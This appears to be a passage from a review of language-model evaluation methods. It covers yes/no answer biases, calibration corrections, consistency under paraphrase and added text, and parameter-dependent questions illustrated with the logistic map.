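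The two terms add up to b when "yes" is listed first, which is the lean a conventional flip test would report. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that lean was −0.91 without reasoning, the largest in the study. The word term was −0.70 and the position term was −0.21, so the model favored the word "no" and, less strongly, the option listed last. The estimate uses only 43% of the planned sets of matching replies, because the others included at least one reply with no readable verdict.

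The word term still combines a lean towards the word "yes" with a lean towards the affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang told the model to reply "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the other way round, and varied the order of the options as before. Huang uses "verdict attachment" for any excess of affirmative replies that remains after averaging over all eight combinations of question, letter assignment and order. The table compares Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, both without reasoning. Positive values indicate a lean towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.

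| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent lean (yes listed first) | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word term | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position term | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment (letters) | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet's lean almost disappears when the verdict no longer depends on the words "yes" and "no", so nearly all of it comes from the words themselves. Luna would pass a balanced flip test, yet when it answers with the letters A and B, it gives the affirmative verdict 71% of the time, even though half the questions ask whether it approves of an action and half ask whether it opposes the same action. The lean was much the same when Huang replaced the letters with 1 and 2, or with plus and minus signs. Luna's word term may be near zero because the model avoids the printed word "yes" about as strongly as it favors the affirmative verdict, so the two cancel out.

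However, Luna's result depends heavily on the verbs "approve" and "oppose". In a supplementary experiment, Huang replaced each pair with two fully rewritten questions about opposite courses of action. Luna's verdict attachment with the letters A and B fell from 0.42 to 0.13, and the interval around the new value includes zero. Its word term grew in size from −0.03 to −0.29, which a flip test could detect. The experiment still shows that a balanced flip test can miss a lean.

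Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters to avoid a lean towards one answer may introduce a lean towards one letter. Claude Opus 5, from 2026, answering without reasoning, chose B about 66% of the time when the options were A and B, whichever verdict B stood for. It had no such preference when the options were 1 and 2.

How much lean a test reveals also depends on how close its questions are for the model. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, where σ is the function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

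p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here θ is the model's view of the action, estimated from ratings on numerical scales instead of yes/no answers. The lean is m, and s describes how gradually the model's answers change as θ changes. If a model has m = 0.4 and s = 0.3, then on an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0), p₊ is 0.79 and p₋ is 0.21, so b is 0.58. When the model is firmly in favor (θ = 1), the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.88, and b falls to 0.11. The same model therefore appears much more biased on hard questions than on easy ones. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no lean on average, but only 3 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it.

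Reasoning before answering reduced the largest leans. With a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, Sonnet 4.5's apparent lean shrank by 0.70. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 without reasoning to 0.32 at low effort and 0.22 at high effort. Its apparent lean stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, so a flip test would have missed the improvement. However, GPT-5.4-mini's apparent lean increased from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort.

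Models also do not always reason when asked to. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls and Luna used none on 60.5%. Evaluators who compare a model with and without reasoning should report how many reasoning tokens it used.

### Is there a general lean towards "no"?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which is called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, do the same. The models gave one-word answers to questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. A neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked for a yes or no to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

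Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing, but finds no clear pattern in German or Polish. The results on plain yes/no questions fit the conclusion about English. In the neutral version of the 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the option equivalent to "no" 1,265 times, but in the yes/no version it answered "no" 2,145 times. All five models shifted towards "no" in the yes/no version. The order of the options could explain part of the shift, because the neutral version always listed the option equivalent to "yes" first.

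The "disagree" questions do not support the conclusion. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which is the first option. The "no" answers should therefore be compared with the first option, which GPT-4o chose 2,129 times. It answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times, which is less often than expected. The same is true of the other four models.

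Huang's flip-pair logic gives a more direct check. If a model says yes when asked whether it agrees with a statement, it should say no when asked whether it disagrees, so its two rates of "yes" should add up to 100%. In Braun's English data they add up to 98% for GPT-4o and to between 120% and 130% for the other four models, so those four lean towards "yes" on this pair of questions. All five models, however, rejected the statement more often when the question contained only that statement than when it offered both options.

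Other studies also found no consistent direction. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" in 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) on balanced sets of yes/no questions. The last example in the prompts had the answer "Yes", so a tendency to repeat the last answer cannot be the cause. Of the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested, 15 leaned towards yes and 14 towards no. Even within one family, Qwen3-0.6B leaned strongly towards yes and Qwen3-14B towards no. Evaluators therefore have to measure the lean for each model and test.

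### Correcting a lean with the model's probabilities

An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can correct a lean without retraining the model. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the log-probability of FALSE from the log-probability of TRUE. If the score is above zero, the model's answer is TRUE. A lean towards FALSE lowers the scores of all questions, so the evaluator corrects it by subtracting the typical score from each one. This is the same as moving the cut-off from zero to the typical score.

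Suppose a model gives the following scores to eight questions.

| Correct answer | Scores |
|---|---|
| TRUE | +0.6, −0.5, −0.9, −2.2 |
| FALSE | −1.2, −2.0, −2.6, −3.2 |

With the cut-off at zero, the model answers TRUE only once, and correctly. It also gets all four FALSE questions right, so its accuracy is 5 out of 8. But most of the TRUE questions score higher than most of the FALSE ones, so the scores separate the two groups better than this accuracy indicates. Three published methods choose a better cut-off in different ways.

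**Contextual calibration**, from Zhao and colleagues, replaces the question in the prompt with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give both answers equal probability for this input, but with one film-review prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input corrects for this, so a real review needs more than 61.8% to count as Positive. In the eight-question example, if "N/A" scored −1.0, that would become the cut-off and the model would get 7 out of 8 right.

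The method raised a small GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 82% with eight examples in the prompt, but the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 65.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The method also has a weakness on questions with two parts. Replacing both parts with "N/A" produces two identical texts, which a model can take as a match, so the input is no longer neutral. When *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

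Zhou and colleagues instead propose **batch calibration**, which uses the test questions themselves. The evaluator averages each answer's log-probability over a batch of questions, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. This requires no answer key, and about ten questions were enough for good results. In the example, the average score is −1.5. Subtracting it makes three of the TRUE scores positive and three of the FALSE scores negative, so the accuracy is 6 out of 8 and the lean is gone. Across 13 language tasks, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

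**RBCorr**, from Bhatt and Ivanova, also subtracts averages, but calculates them from a separate set of questions with known answers, where each answer is equally common. If that set had the same mix of scores as the eight questions, the cut-off would again be −1.5. About 100 questions gave stable results. The largest gain was on bAbI, a test of simple reading comprehension, where the base version of Llama 3.1-8B improved from 59.0% to 87.9% accuracy.

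### What calibration assumes and what it cannot add

Batch calibration assumes TRUE and FALSE are about equally common in the batch. If most of the correct answers are FALSE, a low average score partly reflects the questions, and subtracting it removes information along with the lean. Suppose the TRUE and FALSE questions in the example keep their scores, but only 10% of the questions on a new test are TRUE. The average score then falls to −2.1, which batch calibration uses as the cut-off.

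| Method | Cut-off on the new test | TPR | TNR | Accuracy at 50% TRUE | Accuracy at 10% TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| RBCorr | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 75% |
| Batch calibration | −2.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 75% | 52.5% |

RBCorr's calibration set is balanced by design, so its cut-off does not change. The correction still lowers accuracy on the new test, because a lean towards the more common answer raises accuracy there. To measure how well the model tells TRUE from FALSE, an evaluator can use the balanced correction and report TPR and TNR. Getting the highest accuracy on a test with a known base rate requires a cut-off chosen for that rate. A version of Zhou and colleagues' method uses labelled examples to decide how much of the average to subtract, which raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy by another point.

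Changing the cut-off doesn't make the model better at telling TRUE questions from FALSE ones, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the questions in the same order. In the example, one FALSE question (−1.2) scores higher than one TRUE question (−2.2). No cut-off can get both right, so the best possible result is 7 out of 8. In signal detection terms, calibration changes the criterion but not the sensitivity.

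The large gain on bAbI was possible because Llama already ranked the questions well. Before correction, it gave the same answer to 91% of them. On a balanced test, a model that gives its rarer answer only 9% of the time can score at most 59%, and only if all of those rarer answers are right. Llama scored 59%, so its rarer answers were almost all correct. The instruction-trained version had a weaker lean and gained only 2.1 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, both versions had little lean before correction, and RBCorr changed their accuracy by less than a point.

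A correction is also specific to the conditions in which it was measured. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections from one setting to another and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in lean. Transfers succeeded in 22% of cases when the dataset changed, and in 10% when the model or the prompt format changed. All these calibration results come from direct answering, so they do not show how well the methods work on models that reason before answering.

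Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities that calibration requires. For these models, an evaluator can instead ask opposite versions of each question and combine the answers, as Huang's z does, so that a lean towards one word cancels out. The opposite version has to be unambiguous, which rules out wordings such as "Does it not follow that...?" Another option is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. Huang tried this on 23,035 replies, and classifiers from two different model families found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and they never disagreed about which side the model had taken.

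## Different answers to the same question in other words

Rewording questions can cost a model about as many right answers as it gains, so that its accuracy barely moves, as happened to Gemma3-27B when the logical operators changed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report an exact case. They gave Qwen-3 1.7B, a small 2025 model with its reasoning mode off, 385 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They then asked several rewordings of each question and took the verdict that came up most often. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

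| | Majority verdict correct | Majority verdict not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 43 | 22 | 65 |
| Original answer not correct | 22 | 298 | 320 |
| Total | 65 | 320 | 385 |

Accuracy is 16.9% with both wordings, but the model answered 44 questions correctly under only one wording. Faghih and colleagues report a higher "mismatch rate" of 23.1% for this model, or 89 questions, because they grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the other 45 questions, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

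The study tested 13 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of maths problems. All four use open answers instead of yes or no. Rewording the questions usually changed a model's accuracy by less than five points.

### Pairwise agreement and paraphrastic consistency

The simplest measure of such changes is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer from the model. On a TRUE/FALSE test, two answers to the same question agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong.

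Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, turn this into a formula. Let θ be the share of one problem's wordings that the model answers correctly. For two wordings picked at random, the chance that both answers are right is θ², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − θ)². Paraphrastic consistency is the average over all problems:

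P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²]

Suppose two models take a test of 100 problems with five wordings each, and both score 80%.

- The first is right on all five wordings of 80 problems and wrong on all five wordings of the other 20. Every problem contributes 1, so P_C is 1.0.
- The second is right on four of the five wordings of every problem. Every problem contributes 0.8² + 0.2², so P_C is 0.68.

If the first model answers a question correctly, it will also answer the other wordings correctly. The second model fails on one wording of every problem, so even when it answers one wording correctly, it will get another wrong.

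The lowest P_C a model can have is 1 − 2a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. This minimum is 0.68 at 80% accuracy and 0.905 at 95%, so a very accurate model scores above 0.9 however much its answers vary with wording. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of the variance in correctness that comes from wording, (1 − P_C) / [2a(1 − a)]. This is 0% for the first model above and 100% for the second. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 problems and tested older models on them. One was RoBERTa, a 2019 model that they had trained to judge whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. On one set of these problems it had an accuracy of 84.6% and a P_C of 0.901, so wording accounted for about 38% of the variance.

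The formula allows the same wording to be picked twice. If an evaluator compares only different wordings, a problem with four right answers out of five has six agreeing pairs out of ten, which gives 0.60 instead of 0.68. The gap shrinks as the number of wordings grows, but evaluators who use few wordings should state which version they use.

### Why agreement alone misleads

A model that always gives the same answer has a consistency of 1.0. In the study by Srikanth and colleagues, the two simplest models had a P_C of exactly 100% but accuracies of about 52% on a task of choosing the more plausible of two explanations, probably because they picked the same option every time.

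Random answers can also look fairly consistent. LLaMA 3.1-8B answered TRUE to 21.6% of Thomas's questions. A model that answered TRUE at random at that rate would give matching answers on 0.216² + 0.784² = 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

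With an expected agreement of 66%, an observed 66% gives a kappa of 0 and an observed 83% gives 0.5.

The correction matters for the results in Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*. They asked five models from 2023 to 2025 to answer 200 opinion questions with Yes, No or Neither, and wrote five paraphrases of each question with help from GPT-4o-mini. Their consistency rate is the share of a question's paraphrases that receive the majority answer. The best three models scored about 90% or 91%, but a model that answered yes at random nine times out of ten, whatever the question, would also score about 90%.

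The models differ much more in kappa, which was between 0.64 and 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B. The last two also gave the same answer as each other on 92.9% of prompts. Both results would make sense if they gave one answer to most questions, but the study does not report how often each model said yes.

A few changed answers can lower kappa sharply when the correct answer to nearly every question in a set is yes, because the expected agreement is then close to 1. Evaluators can help readers by also reporting the raw agreement and the share of each answer. When the questions have correct answers, they should report TPR and TNR too, because kappa doesn't measure whether a stable answer is right.

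### FormInv: one theorem in several wordings

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) applied paraphrase testing to mathematics. It shares an author with ChaosBench-Logic v2, which also includes paraphrased questions. Thomas and Thomas selected theorems from Mathlib, a library of proofs checked by the program Lean, and had GPT-4o reword each one in about six ways. Some rewordings changed the grammar, some reversed a comparison (from √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x), and some replaced a term such as "prime" with its definition. Nine models then judged whether each statement was TRUE or FALSE. Two were reasoning models, and most of the others answered directly, with a limit of 20 tokens.

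Thomas and Thomas first measure the share of theorems that a model gets right in every wording. On the initial set of 50 theorems, this share was 82% for DeepSeek V3, which had an accuracy of 96.4%, and 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an accuracy of 86.0%. Most of this gap follows from the difference in accuracy, as they acknowledge. If errors were independent, a model with 96.4% accuracy would get all seven wordings right 77% of the time, and one with 86% accuracy would do so 35% of the time. When Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's errors at random across the test, the spread between the models was 40 points, more than the 32 they observed.

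Their second measure, the conditional inconsistency rate, is designed to avoid the problem. It is the share of theorems that a model judges correctly in the original wording but gets wrong in at least one rewording, out of all those it judges correctly in the original. All nine models were right about the original wording of 43 theorems. Of these, DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for two (4.7%) and Haiku for 18 (41.9%). The result was similar on a larger set of 103 theorems, with rates of 9.5% and 41.7%.

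However, all of these theorems are true, so a model that always said TRUE would have a conditional inconsistency rate of 0%. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false version of each of the 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition, and tested two models on these as well. Haiku changed from a right to a wrong answer on 39.6% of the true theorems but only 14.6% of the false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.8% and 6.7%. These results rule out a lean towards TRUE in either model, but a lean towards FALSE would produce this asymmetry and may account for part of Haiku's high rate.

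DeepSeek V3 was not included in this test, but in a small pilot with five false theorems in five wordings each, it answered TRUE to 8 of the 25 statements, the most of the eight models tested. Haiku answered TRUE to two. Some of DeepSeek's apparent consistency on true theorems may therefore come from a tendency to answer TRUE. Five theorems are too few to settle this, but the ninefold difference between the two models cannot be attributed to wording alone without a balanced test.

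### Which rewordings change the answer

The models in FormInv had trouble with different kinds of rewording. On the initial set, Sonnet 4.6 got 16.7% of the reversed comparisons wrong and GPT-4o got none wrong. When a definition replaced a term, GPT-4o did worse, with an error rate of 10% against Sonnet's 6%. A benchmark's choice of rewordings can therefore affect which model scores higher. But the numbers are small, and Sonnet's error rate on reversed comparisons fell to 8.3% on the larger set.

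In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms, or by adding expressions that seek agreement, in a normal and a stronger form. Many models became more likely to say yes when the question sought agreement. Models had particular trouble with antonyms, which turn a question into its opposite, as in Huang's flip pairs. Some of these tendencies were present before the models' final stages of training, which did not fully remove them.

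A slight change in wording can greatly change a model's answer. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a Google model for medical images and text, on chest X-rays. For one image, the question "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) produced a near-certain yes. When they asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, the probability of yes, relative to no, fell to about 35%.

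### Irrelevant text before the question

Adding irrelevant text to an otherwise unchanged question also preserves the correct answer. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

Their method accounts for the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten random texts. For each question, Δ is the change in the share of correct answers when the text is added. The change in accuracy is the average of Δ, and instability is the average of its absolute value. If one question falls from 90% to 50% correct and another rises from 50% to 90%, accuracy does not change but instability is 40 points.

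Even if the added text had no effect, chance would produce some instability. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers differs by about 13 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by resampling the answers given without added text, and subtract it. The table shows the corrected results for four models without reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows the average fall in accuracy on the tenth of questions where it fell most.

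| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Fall on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but on a tenth of the questions its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Adding only ten tokens of text also had some effect, as did adding more realistic text such as random web pages.

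Evaluators cannot deal with this by listing fragile questions, because different models had trouble with different ones. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. The changes were somewhat larger on questions where a model's answers already varied without added text, but that variation did not predict whether the text would help or hurt.

### Do the rewordings mean the same thing?

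A changed answer is evidence against the model only if the correct answer stayed the same. In FormInv, GPT-4o sometimes changed the correct answer when it reworded a statement. One theorem states that a number which divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each", which is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. The answer key counted models as wrong when they correctly answered FALSE. Thomas and Thomas checked 15 rewordings of this type and found seven faulty. Excluding those seven lowered the models' error rate on this type from 22% to about 11%.

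Thomas and Thomas propose finding such mistakes by looking for rewordings that most models get wrong after getting the original right. They applied this method to MathCheck, a benchmark of maths problems, where it flagged 4 of 129 rewordings. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth among four models, though it is only one problem behind the third-placed model and two behind the second. The method missed four other faulty rewordings that Thomas and Thomas found by reading 40 of the problems themselves. It would also flag sound rewordings that most models get wrong because they are hard, so using it to clean a benchmark could remove questions that reveal real weaknesses the models share.

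Faulty rewordings probably also explain some of the results of Faghih and colleagues. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and two automatic checks to filter them, then had people judge a sample. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the human judgments matched the filter 92.4% of the time. Each problem had about eight rewordings, so if the other 7.6% were faulty rewordings spread at random, about half of the problems would have at least one. The study's strictest measure requires a correct answer to every wording, so faulty rewordings affect it most. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original problems and 70.0% on this measure, and faulty rewordings could explain much of the drop.

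Average accuracy over all wordings was 4.3 points lower than on the original problems for GPT-4.1 and 4.4 points lower for Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study. This also suggests that sensitivity to wording is not the main cause, because the weaker model should then have lost much more.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using GPT-5 as a second checker of the paraphrases. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini. It barely changed for weak models, from 13.7% to 13.1% for LLaMA-3 8B and from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen-3 0.6B. So the weak models' inconsistency is real, but for strong models on easy maths, a large part of the inconsistency first measured came from the paraphrases.

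Alhetelah and Ahmad ask opinion questions that are even harder to reword faithfully. They treat "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" as equivalent to "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" Someone who wants universities or donors to pay, for example, could reasonably say yes to the first and no to the second. Only one person checked the paraphrases.

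### Misread replies and random variation

Rewording can also change the form of a reply. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, reworded 150 requests in five ways each and gave them to five small models from 2025. Some of the requests asked for only a label or a single choice. When these were reworded, the models often replied in conversational prose, which a program looking for an exact label will misjudge. Only about 22% of the replies to the reworded versions of these requests contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng say that the other 78% or so were outside the set of permitted answers. That would mean no reply gave a permitted but wrong label, so the 78% may include some ordinary wrong answers.

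*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that scoring methods create part of the sensitivity to wording that researchers report. This is plausible wherever a program scores replies by matching fixed text. "FALSE" and "That isn't the case" express the same verdict, but an exact-match program will accept only the first. Evaluators can reduce the problem by rewording only the question and keeping the answer-format instruction unchanged, as Thomas and Thomas did in FormInv, where every prompt asked for "exactly TRUE or FALSE". Evaluators can also report invalid replies separately from changed verdicts.

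Answers may also differ because of random variation. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly, without rewording them. Small models typically answered only 50% to 85% of the questions consistently, while medium-sized ones seemed to do much better. If a paraphrase study takes only one random answer per wording, this variation would look like an effect of the wording.

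Most of the studies above avoid random variation by making the model always choose the most probable next token, but a tiny shift in a nearly even choice then counts as much as a complete reversal. Thomas and Thomas therefore repeated part of FormInv with eight random answers to each wording. They called a change systematic if the model was right in at most a quarter of its answers to the reworded theorem. For Haiku, the systematic rate was 35.4%, compared with 37.5% for changes of any kind. For Sonnet 4.6, it was 10.6%, compared with 12.8%. Random variation therefore explains little of the inconsistency in these two models.

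### Voting over several wordings

One remedy is to ask each question in several ways and take the majority answer. How well this works depends on how the errors are distributed, and the two models with 80% accuracy described earlier are the extreme cases. A vote over five wordings would raise the second model to 100%, because it gets four out of five right on every problem. The first would stay at 80%, because its wrong answers are the same in every wording. Voting can also lower accuracy on problems where the model is usually wrong. If it has a 40% chance of being right on each wording and the errors are independent, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

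Faghih and colleagues found that voting seldom helped. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, the majority answer was more accurate than the answer to the original question in 8 of 52 cases, less accurate in 39 and equal in 5. Voting did make up for bad rewordings. On GSM8K, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from an average of 89.7% over all the wordings to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% on the original problems. *Exploring coherence of LLMs in multilingual question answering*, however, cites work from 2025 in which evaluating several paraphrases together improved accuracy. Voting also can't correct a lean towards one answer, because a model that answers FALSE too often will usually do so in most wordings.

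Faghih and colleagues also asked models to write their own paraphrases of a question before answering it, and report that this improved performance for six of seven models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The share of correct answers rose for those six, but so did the share of wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% correct and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% correct and 68.2% wrong. The main change was that it attempted more questions, and a smaller proportion of its answers were right.

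### Training on paraphrases

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for this kind of self-consistency. *RoParQ* (2025) found that training on paraphrased questions made small models about as consistent as much larger ones.

This has a risk, because the easiest way for a model to become consistent is to ignore the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma only to give similar probabilities of yes and no to both wordings of a question. The model learned to answer yes to everything, so its answers to the two wordings agreed almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance.

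They then added a second term to the training objective, which penalises wrong answers:

loss = difference between the two wordings + λ × error on the correct answers

The number λ sets how much weight accuracy gets. On 158 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second, balanced set of 250 questions, that share fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The method needs questions with known answers, and it was less effective on the second set of images.

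### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering usually makes models more consistent, but the benefit depends on the task. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the results for the 8B model. Mismatch is the share of questions on which the original verdict differed from the majority verdict.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Mismatch, off | Mismatch, on |
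|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 81.1% | 100% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.2% | 95.9% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 47.4% | 72.9% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% | 20.2% |

Mismatch fell by almost half or more on the first three benchmarks but rose on SimpleQA, where reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The comparison is inexact because the two modes were scored on different numbers of questions (for instance, 382 and 262 on TruthfulQA).

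Reasoning also reduced the effect of irrelevant text. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason in writing, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and its loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4. GPT-5.4 improved sharply from no reasoning to low effort, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce its losses on the worst-affected questions. At high effort it made almost no new calculation errors, and most of the remaining errors came from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule.

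On FormInv's initial set of theorems, the reasoning models were not clearly more consistent than the others. A rewording led o4-mini to a wrong answer on 10.0% of the theorems it had judged correctly. For DeepSeek R1 the figure was 18.4%, which was worse than for most of the models that answered directly. On 100 harder theorems, however, o4-mini and R1 were the most consistent of the nine models.

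Evidence on more recent reasoning models is thin. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning on and off. In both modes, each model gave the same verdict to both wordings of at least nine of the ten moral scenarios. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect of reasoning in either direction.

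## Questions whose answer depends on a parameter

A model should give the same answer when a question is reworded, but its answer should often change when a number in the question changes. The logistic map from the first section is a useful example because the correct answers can be worked out. It turns a population x, measured as a share of the largest possible population, into r·x·(1 − x) at the next step. "Is the logistic map chaotic at this r?" is a parameter-dependent question, and its answer switches between TRUE and FALSE several times as r rises.

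### The logistic map at six values of r

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast two almost identical starting points separate. Suppose two populations differ by a tiny amount. One step of the map multiplies that difference by the size of the map's slope, |r(1 − 2x)|. The exponent is the average logarithm of this factor over a long run:

λ = average of ln |r(1 − 2x)|

After n steps, the difference is about e^(λn) times its original size. If λ is negative, small differences die out and the population settles into a steady value or a repeating cycle. If λ is positive, small differences grow while x stays between 0 and 1, so the population behaves chaotically.

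At r = 3.2, the population ends up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. The slopes at these two points have sizes of 0.083 and 1.917, and their product is 0.16. λ is therefore ½ · ln 0.16 = −0.92, so a small difference shrinks to 40% of its size in an average step. At r = 4, λ is ln 2, or 0.69. Small differences double in an average step, so an error of one part in a billion ruins a forecast after about 30 steps.

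| r | Long-run behaviour | λ | Is it chaotic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Cycle of 2 values | −0.92 | FALSE |
| 3.5 | Cycle of 4 values | −0.87 | FALSE |
| 3.7 | Never repeats | 0.35 | TRUE |
| 3.83 | Cycle of 3 values | −0.37 | FALSE |
| 3.9 | Never repeats | 0.50 | TRUE |
| 4.0 | Never repeats | 0.69 | TRUE |

The steady population becomes a cycle of two values at r = 3, a cycle of four at about 3.45 and a cycle of eight at about 3.54. The doublings come closer together until chaos begins at about 3.57. The population is chaotic for most values of r above that, but there are infinitely many gaps, called periodic windows, where it settles into a cycle again. The widest starts at about 3.828 with a cycle of three values, and r = 3.83 lies just inside it.

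The answer at 3.83 depends on what "chaotic" means. Chaotic paths still exist, but they are unstable, and almost every starting point leads to the cycle. The question would therefore be clearer if it specified the long-run behaviour from a typical starting point.

The next table shows how four imaginary responders would answer the six questions.

| Responder | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.83 | 3.9 | 4.0 | Correct |
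|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This map is chaotic" | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | 3 of 6 |
| "Chaotic above 3.8" | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | 4 of 6 |
| "Chaotic above 3.57" | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | 5 of 6 |
| Computes λ | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | 6 of 6 |

Thomas gives the threshold near 3.57 as an example of a numerical fact that models fail to supply. A model that used only this threshold would still be wrong at r = 3.83, which lies inside a window, but few tests would reveal the error. The windows take up roughly 10% of the range from 3.57 to 4, so the rule "chaotic above 3.57" would be right for about 99% of values of r picked at random between 0 and 4. To catch the mistake, an evaluator has to deliberately choose values inside a window.

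### Four causes of a wrong answer

All three imperfect responders are wrong at r = 3.83, so this question alone cannot show why. There are at least four possible causes, and each requires a different follow-up question.

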